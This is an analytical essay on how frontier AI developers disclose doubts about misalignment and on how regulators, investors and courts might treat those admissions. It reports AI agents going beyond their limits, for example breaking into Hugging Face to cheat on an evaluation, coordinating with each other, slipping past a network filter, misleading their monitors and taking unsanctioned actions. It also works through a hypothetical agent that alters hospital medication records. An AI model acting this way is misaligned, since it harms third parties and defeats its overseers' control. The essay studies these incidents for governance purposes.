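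The argument behind the rating is careful, but much of it rests on judgement. In the Risk Report, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere would very likely have been noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. A sudden change would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

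### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had more serious effects outside the laboratory. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards in an internal test of their hacking ability when they compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

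OpenAI has acknowledged that the models broke in to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The agents also coordinated their activity. Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that this is why he no longer considers the risk from groups of agents purely theoretical.

The agents were doing a hacking test without their usual restraints, so the incident does not show that the public version of these models is likely to break into companies. But the victim was a company with no part in the test, and there was no malicious user, so a rule covering only people with harmful purposes would not have applied to anyone.

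### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. The sources described unreleased models that had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One idea under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies.

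OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models even if that was expensive. In these replies, neither company disputed the account or confirmed its details.

The report deserves some weight because it draws on two dozen sources, and their claims are consistent with what OpenAI has published about Astra. But Mills writes that "many" employees hold these doubts, which could mean thirty people or half the staff. Worried employees are also probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The most alarming claim, that models produce misleading reasoning to satisfy their monitors, would be much more significant if the models did this unprompted than if testers had instructed them to.

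An official can't check any of this from a news article. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK. Testimony would help because lawmakers could ask what each model had done and under what instructions.

### Which rules cover misalignment

The main government rules on AI cover loss of control as well as misuse, so their scope does not explain why governments would ignore developers' doubts about alignment. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also covers this risk, and New York has amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The table adds the two companies' own frameworks.

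| Instrument | Misuse | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | A named risk alongside the others |
| California's act | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction | Models that evade control, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, some deception of the developer |
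| Anthropic's framework | Thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons | A separate threat model for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical thresholds in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Mainly a danger that safeguards must address once a model has crossed a threshold |

California's act covers some internal use. OpenAI's compliance document includes unreleased models "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

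The instruments differ more in what happens after a doubt is raised. Anthropic still handles doubts about known biological weapons as it did with Opus 4. In the Opus 5 card, it concedes that it can't be fully confident whether a model passes the relevant threshold, but applies the protections anyway. When its doubts about alignment grew, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, then released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 for general use with the worse rating. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the framework had so far taken effect mainly for human misuse.

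The popular explanation that misuse can be measured and misalignment can't is partly right, but measurements of misuse are also rough, and the safeguards can fail unnoticed. Anthropic discovered that its chemical and biological filters had had a gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report.

Developers can guard against misuse without knowing which side of the threshold a model is on, because a filter that blocks questions about pathogens is useful either way. The nearest equivalents for misalignment are isolation and monitoring. Isolation failed in the Hugging Face case, and monitoring is getting harder. The lack of a similar precaution for misalignment probably explains more of the difference between the two than measurement does.

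Rules were also written for misuse partly because governments have employed specialists in pathogens and hacking for decades, while hardly anyone outside AI research had reason to ask whether a computer program was concealing its intentions. But UK AISI ran alignment tests on Opus 5, so at least one government has people who work on the question.

The EU Code is the best counterexample to the claim that rules neglect misalignment. But it has developers define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and may also consider what it tends to do. A developer can therefore address loss of control by showing that its model could not escape oversight, without showing that it would not do so if it could. This approach is sensible for weak models but harder to use for a model like Astra, which can sometimes evade its monitors. OpenAI's request for US legislation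 also emphasises capability. After its agents had gone rogue, the company called for "mandatory, capability-based" rules, including independent assessments and incident reports, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

Regulators could avoid some of the difficulty by basing rules on conditions they can observe. Anthropic's threat model concerns systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act autonomously and conceal what they do. An inspector could check how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access without a theory of the model's goals.

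OpenAI has proposed something close to this for the industry. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed a shared capability limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published.

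## Whether the admissions are warnings, strategy or marketing

OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for limits on their own work, and many people doubt that they mean it. The companies' motives matter because an official who thinks an admission is a sales pitch will probably ignore it.

### Four ways to read an admission

The companies may believe what they write. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting slower progress: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face unprompted. He worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Defenders consider such fears sincere. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Saanya Ojha rejects the charge that Amodei writes this way to protect his market position. If the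 defenders are right, we would expect the companies to make sacrifices they could have avoided.

Others see the admissions as a regulatory strategy. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of attempting "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay an attempt to curb China through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If these critics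 are right, we should expect a company to back rules that cost its rivals more than they cost it.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has long criticised talk of dangerous AI as hype. A company that calls its model dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. If such warnings are marketing, they should describe impressive dangers and become stronger when the company has something to sell. Some readers took the September essay for a ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

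The most ordinary explanation for the admissions is legal caution. Lawyers advise companies to mention anything that might later go wrong. If that is the reason, the wording would depend more on the legal duties attached to a document than on the test results.

These motives can coexist. A chief executive may fear the technology, prefer rules that suit his company and let lawyers edit what he says publicly. Quartz described Amodei's January 2026 essay as both a threat assessment and a positioning statement. It is more useful to ask which motive changed what a company did.

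### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it and isn't bound by it, so an insincere company can send it as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is an action that an insincere company would lose too much by copying.

Anthropic's blog post of 4 June 2026 committed the company to very little, so a company with no concern for safety could have published the same post. In it, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reported. Five days later Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic had asked for a coordinated option and had not promised to hold back alone, so the release did not contradict the post.

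The July letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies also required little of the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked the US government to help prepare tools for pacing development and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

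An action can be expensive without revealing a company's motives. Suppose a six-week delay costs a company $2 billion in lost sales and earns it goodwill worth $0.5 billion. A company that cares only about profit would not delay. A company that would also pay $3 billion for the safety the delay adds to its next model would delay, so an observer can tell the two apart. Now suppose the delay also prevents a theft of the model, which either company would pay $2 billion to avoid. Both companies would then delay, and the observer could not tell them apart, even though the delay costs as much as before.

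Let C be the cost of a delay, B the benefits any company would get from it, and V the extra value that only a sincere company places on safety. A delay distinguishes a sincere company from an insincere one only if B < C < B + V. Arguments about companies' sincerity are usually about C, but B matters just as much and is harder to see.

### What the pauses and delays cost

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, because people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. OpenAI had no product that depended on GPT-2, so it gave up little by withholding the model and gained considerable publicity. The decision therefore doesn't refute critics who call the episode marketing. But OpenAI published the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which a company interested only in publicity had little reason to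 volunteer.

The training pauses of 2026 were more expensive. Training at OpenAI and Anthropic was interrupted in the summer. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because an agent in a training run had got past a network filter, the Press Trust of India reported.

All of these pauses followed incidents. A company whose software has just broken into somebody else's servers might stop solely because of the risk of lawsuits and investigations. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether the companies acted from conviction or from fear of liability. They are better evidence against the view that the admissions are marketing, since a company can advertise a dangerous model without interrupting its training.

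OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, because it had planned to release the model in October. It cited the model's dishonesty and disregard for permission, which make a poor sales pitch. A company that wanted to advertise would say its model was too powerful. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April fits the marketing reading much better. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the company.

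Still, ordinary prudence could explain the shelving. Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A carmaker might hold back such a car to protect its customers or to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the value of the improvement. Barez welcomed the decision but wanted outsiders to be able to find out how OpenAI had made it.

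Anthropic's training delay is the most interesting case because, on Amodei's account, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026).

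One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker answered that Anthropic had simply missed its schedule and presented the slip as moral restraint. A better objection is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, which it had to file before selling shares, and said there that the delay was to protect its model weights from theft. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company with no interest in safety would also delay to protect them. Amodei's essay gives alignment as a second reason for the delay, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the six weeks it accounts for.

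January may provide a better test, because Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the improvements are inadequate. If Anthropic had secured the weights by then and still waited for better alignment while its rivals released new models, the risk of theft would no longer explain the delay.

Anthropic's other commitments constrain it less than they appear to. The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve later ones, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not fully provided such access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

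A sincere company might behave in the same way. If every developer would accept a slowdown but the first to slow down would lose customers, each will take small steps on its own and ask for a law to require the rest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the developers' position in these terms, adding that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Both the sincere reading and the strategic one therefore predict small unilateral steps.

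### Which rules the companies ask for

Support for regulation in general doesn't show which of those two readings is right either, but the details of the rules might. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Models above a computing-power threshold would undergo mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the tests revealed unacceptable risk.

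The September essay added a call for a slower pace, and Amodei (2026) turned that call into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By then he wanted authorities to be able to stop training and internal use as well as release.

Ng's version of the regulatory capture charge, that regulation would hurt small open-source developers, fits these proposals badly. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and also meet a size test, such as $500 million in AI revenue. But the exemption may be less generous in practice. In a discussion of the California and New York laws, Lawfare noted that startups dispute that such revenue thresholds spare them the burden of compliance.

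Amodei's positions on state law and liability also fit poorly with the charge that Anthropic wants to control its own regulation. He opposes broad federal override of state safety laws and says that compliance should not shield a company from liability. A company with that aim would usually want one mild federal law that overrides the states and protects compliant firms from lawsuits. Anthropic also backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that apply to it.

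A narrower version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Rules for the largest developers bind Google, Meta and OpenAI, and a compulsory wait helps whichever company is behind. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic might gain if everyone had to slow down. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Limiting the pace of such work would hurt Anthropic too, and the public evidence doesn't show which company would lose most.

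Days after the June essay, government officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable 5. According to Sacks, the company refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The power Amodei had asked for depended on third-party assessment and came with protection against arbitrary decisions, so the refusal may be less hypocritical than it looks. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suspects that an order based on contested facts was not what Amodei had in mind.

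OpenAI's lobbying record is less consistent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, asked Congress for licensing in 2023 and argued against prior approval in 2025. In between, the company opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill. Engadget's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* reported that OpenAI called for stronger safeguards in California after the incidents of 2026. OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the evidence, or only its lobbying strategy because of a scandal.

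### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $93.5 billion, and the company's valuation reached $2 trillion that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. If danger helps to sell AI, one would expect Anthropic to have used it in the prospectus.

Mowshowitz concluded nearly the opposite, that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal business as possible. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will not pace the frontier alone, which is hard to reconcile with the tone of Amodei's essays.

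The danger does appear in the section on risk factors, which runs to 69,800 words. Meta's ran to 15,600, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum's ran to 50,400, so length alone is weak evidence of how dangerous a technology is.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mentioning "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is less common. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic also concedes in the filing that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that its safeguards may prove inadequate. Legal caution explains most of the filing's risk section well, but it doesn't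 explain the essays, since few lawyers would advise a chief executive to publish one about a delayed product 11 days after the listing.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Michael Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay. This might mean that investors reward restraint. But Amodei also wrote in that essay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Some investors may have bought the stock because of what Claude could do and ignored the delay.

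Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. The evidence probably doesn't support a more precise conclusion, and it supports even less about OpenAI.

### Whether sincerity matters to a regulator

An official may be able to act without settling why a developer admitted doubt. American courts generally let one side use the other side's statements as evidence against it, whatever the motive behind them. By the same logic, an official can rely on OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI knew the model best and would have trouble arguing later that nobody had any doubt. In the Larch example, a law that allowed a hold after a rule-out failure would work just as well if the developer had published its doubt to impress customers.

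If claims of danger help to sell a model, a company's admission may serve its interests and exaggerate the problem. Officials therefore cannot assume, as people often do, that the admissions must be true because they go against the companies' interests. They need an independent check, which is sometimes available. According to Freedom Bunker, UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July 2026, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Because the institute recorded these results itself, suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates for effect does not explain them.

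The more serious objection is that a company which decides what to disclose also influences what officials worry about. Bender and her co-authors argued in 2023 that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from harms that AI systems were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Amodei's June proposal would limit the blocking power to four risks, none of which covers harms of that kind. He reasonably argues that a narrow power is harder to abuse, but a regulator who adopted his list would also leave those harms out.

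Companies can withhold evidence even about a risk they discuss often. In November METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that AI doing research might account for 80% of the speed-up. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic may have had good security or commercial reasons.

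A company's motive matters more for these omissions than for its admissions, because it can help officials work out what the company may have left out. If a company discloses risks to appear powerful, officials should ask about failures that would make it look incompetent, such as a filter that stopped working. If it discloses them to burden its rivals, they should ask about risks specific to its own products. Officials will need the power to demand answers, since the company has little reason to volunteer them in either case.

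## When disclosing a risk protects the company that discloses it

People harmed by a model can sue its developer, and the developer's published doubts then become evidence. American law sometimes reduces or cancels a company's liability to someone who was warned. Whether an admission in a system card would have that effect depends mostly on who is suing.

Suppose a newly listed American developer sells Alder, an AI model that carries out long computer tasks. In Alder's system card, the developer writes that its tests could not rule out that Alder would break into computers its user has no right to enter. A delivery firm uses Alder to repair its scheduling software. While trying to get around a locked database, Alder gets into a nearby hospital's systems and overwrites some medication records. A patient gets the wrong drug and suffers kidney damage, and the developer's share price falls by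 a quarter. An investor, the delivery firm and the patient all sue the developer.

### The investor

A warning helps the developer most against the investor, because her complaint is that the company misled her.

The best-known protection is the safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which covers forward-looking statements such as forecasts and plans. A company can use it if it identified the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could cause a different result. Even without such warnings, an investor has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Most courts treat the warnings and the speaker's lack of knowledge as alternative defences, so good warnings can protect a company even for a forecast it privately doubted.

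The sentence about Alder's tests describes evidence the developer already has. It isn't a forecast, and it needs no safe harbour as long as it is true. Its legal value is that it can protect more optimistic statements. If the developer also wrote that it expected its safeguards to prevent break-ins, the sentence about the tests could serve as the cautionary statement for that forecast.

Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour, so it does not cover Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026. Investors can sue over a prospectus under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for material misstatements and misleading omissions even if nobody meant to deceive. But Section 11 measures damages from the offering price, which was $83 according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).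 An investor who bought at the opening price of $111.50 and sued with the shares at $60 would have lost $51.50 a share but could recover at most $23. She would also have to show that her shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). That could be difficult, because Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

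Companies going public can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution". A court reads an optimistic statement together with the warnings around it and asks whether, taken as a whole, they would mislead a reasonable investor. In 1993 a federal appeals court relied on this doctrine in ruling against people who had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The sellers had said they believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but they had also explained in detail why it might not. The court added that vague, boilerplate warnings would ordinarily not be enough.

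Companies therefore have a reason to be thorough, which may help to explain the length of Anthropic's risk section. Some of its warnings are quite specific. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This warning would make it harder for an investor to complain later that Anthropic had overstated its knowledge of its models' alignment.

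In some courts, a warning stops protecting a company once the risk it describes has come true. In spring 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data of hundreds of thousands of users. Its parent company, Alphabet, didn't tell investors. Its next two quarterly reports said that its risk factors, which presented privacy failures as something that could happen, had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let investors sue because a company can mislead by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The Sixth Circuit took a different view in 2015, saying that risk factors are about the future and are not where investors learn what has already happened.

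Anthropic followed the stricter rule for at least one risk. According to NDTV Profit, the company told investors that a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used its Claude Code tool in September 2025 to attack roughly 30 targets, succeeding in a few cases. CBS News also lists a warning that Anthropic's models could gain access to other organisations' systems. The models had already done this, and under *Alphabet* the company would need to tell investors that. But Anthropic had publicised those incidents itself months earlier, so few investors could claim that it hid them.

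The investor would probably lose if Alder had never broken into anything before she bought her shares, but she would have a case if it had done so in testing by then and the developer still wrote only that it "could".

### The customer

The delivery firm had access to the system card, but the contract it signed will probably matter more. Software contracts usually limit what a customer can claim, and American courts mostly enforce those limits between businesses when the loss is only financial. Courts are much less willing to enforce them when a consumer is physically injured. Anthropic told investors that customers might sue even over agents they had configured or supervised themselves, and that its terms of use might not prove "enforceable or adequate", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

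Under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug generally fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor. A patient who never heard of a side effect then has no claim against the maker for not telling her. Alder's developer could argue by analogy that it only had to warn the delivery firm.

The analogy is weak because a doctor examines the patient, knows the alternatives and owes her a duty of care, whereas the delivery firm has no contact with the hospital's patients and probably employs nobody who can judge how serious a rule-out failure is. Courts have also refused to apply the rule where the doctor's judgement plays little part, as in some mass vaccinations. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court refused to apply it to a manufacturer that had advertised directly to patients, and AI developers also advertise directly to the public.

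Even a warning that the customer read and understood doesn't excuse a defective design. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American product liability law, says that if a company can reasonably design a danger out of a product, it must do so rather than just warn about it. The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle the same year. A mechanic had mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, although a label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The tyre exploded, and the manufacturer had to pay despite the warning because a safer design was available and competitors were using it.

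The delivery firm would therefore ask what the developer could have changed. If Alder would have worked just as well with access only to internet addresses the customer had approved, the warning is a poor defence for giving it access to the whole internet. The warning is a stronger defence if no such safeguard existed. Courts have not settled whether product liability law covers AI models, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. Many courts would also limit a business that lost only money to claims under its contract.

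### When the government approves the warning

A warning protects a company much more when federal law blocks claims that it should have been stronger. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress, by requiring a specific warning on cigarette packets, had overridden, or "preempted", state-law claims that tobacco companies should have put stronger warnings in their advertising after 1969. Claims for fraud and broken promises could still proceed.

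Drug makers get much less protection from federal approval. In 2000 a Vermont clinic injected Diana Levine with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. Wyeth's label, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, mentioned this danger but did not rule out the method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the damages she won from Wyeth because the company could have strengthened the label without waiting for the FDA. Wyeth could have avoided liability only with "clear evidence" that the agency would have refused the change.

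*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), a case about thigh-bone fractures among people taking the osteoporosis drug Fosamax, defined that evidence. The company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve the warning. A judge decides whether the company has shown this.

No federal agency approves system cards, so Alder's developer has neither kind of protection. Levine's case also suggests that the developer's warning may have been inadequate. Like Wyeth, the developer named a danger but still presented the dangerous way of using its product as acceptable. A future licensing law could protect developers better if Congress wrote it so that federal approval of a model's warnings barred claims under state law.

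### The bystander

The patient didn't buy Alder or invest in its developer, and she never saw the system card. The assumption-of-risk defence requires that a person knew of a danger and voluntarily accepted it, and she did neither. Even reading the card wouldn't have let her protect herself, because it doesn't identify whose computers Alder will enter.

California's Supreme Court recognised this difference in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), after a defective car veered across a road and hit another car. The court reasoned that a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable manufacturer, but people in an oncoming car cannot, so they deserve at least as much protection as the buyer and perhaps more.

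The admission might still reduce what the developer pays. If the card told customers to restrict Alder's access and the delivery firm ignored this, a jury could assign part of the blame to the firm. That would shift some of the cost from the developer to the firm, but none to the patient.

She could lose for other reasons, because she has to prove that Alder changed the records and that its developer was careless or its design defective. The hospital has a further difficulty, because courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that lost trade because of the Aliso Canyon gas leak. Hugging Face might have faced the same objection if it had sued OpenAI over lost business.

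A bystander harmed in a catastrophe might win a lawsuit and still not collect the money. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal. OpenAI counts economic harm as severe when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

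### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation concerns "unfair or deceptive acts" and potential harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). When it confirmed the investigation, the FTC did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

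Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. The agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, and plans to seek testimony from top executives, according to an Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

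The request for marketing materials matters because deception depends on the overall impression a company gives to reasonable consumers. The FTC has long held that fine print does not correct a misleading headline. If Alder's developer had advertised it as safe to leave unattended, the admission in the system card would not make the advertisement acceptable, and it would help show that the company had reason to know the claim was misleading.

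A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A warning can make an injury avoidable for customers, but it does little for people who are not customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that let people create cheques online without properly verifying that they owned the bank accounts. Many of the victims had never dealt with the company.

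The FTC could use the same reasoning to protect people like the patient, but it may not want to. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as aimed more at American industry leadership than at regulation. States can bring their own cases, and eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before the subpoenas.

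### Disclosure as proof of knowledge

An admission can also create liability. The patient must show that the developer should have foreseen the break-in, and the system card provides most of that proof. If she can also show that the developer consciously disregarded a known danger, California law allows punitive damages on top of compensation. Anthropic lists this among its own risks, warning that its public statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

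Employees' remarks can have the same effect. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The State of AI. Federal courts generally allow an employee's statement about matters within their job to be used as evidence against their employer.

A rule-out failure is only moderate proof of knowledge, though. It shows that the developer knew Alder might break into other systems, which is weaker than knowing that it would. If the developer added safeguards in response, it can also use the card to show that it took care. Saying nothing also carries legal risk. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a landmark asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to test their products. A developer that avoided testing so that it wouldn't know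 the risks could still be liable for those the tests would have shown.

Developers are more specific about risks in their system cards than in their prospectuses. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in its prospectus, and in the passive voice, while its system cards describe particular failures in detail. If developers cared only about liability, we would expect the opposite, because warnings in a prospectus protect them, while bystanders can use system cards against them. State disclosure duties may explain some of the detail in system cards.

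### When warnings become routine

A warning can protect the company that issues it in court even if hardly anyone heeds it. Companies also have a reason to warn too often, since they can lose a lawsuit for omitting a warning but are rarely penalised for adding an unnecessary one.

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, is the standard example. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm. For carcinogens, they generally must warn once the exposure would cause one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. Private parties can sue over a missing warning and keep a quarter of the penalty, so Californians see these warnings in car parks, in hotels and at Disneyland. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers needed them too, and the state then exempted coffee because it did not consider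 the drink a significant cancer risk.

The economists Lisa Robinson, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2016 that warnings like these don't distinguish serious risks from minor ones. A product barely over the limit can carry much the same text as one far over it. But the law may still reduce harm, because companies can avoid the warning by removing the chemical. Most business leaders interviewed by researchers at the Silent Spring Institute, which studies chemicals and health, said the law had prompted them to reformulate products. A developer that has to publish its doubts might similarly resolve some of them first, whether or not anyone would have read them.

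Better direct evidence that people stop noticing warnings comes from medicine. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but a doctor who gets used to ignoring alerts can miss one that matters. The Supreme Court noted in Merck's case that the FDA guards against excessive warnings partly because they can overshadow more important ones.

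Investors seem to overlook changes in how companies describe their risks. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found that when American companies changed the wording of their regular financial reports, especially the risk factors, their shares tended to do worse over the following months. Prices barely reacted when the reports came out, which suggests that investors had stopped comparing the text with the previous version. Officials who read system cards could make the same mistake. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in July 2026 to "low" in September, but the new rating would have sounded reassuring to anyone who had forgotten the earlier one.

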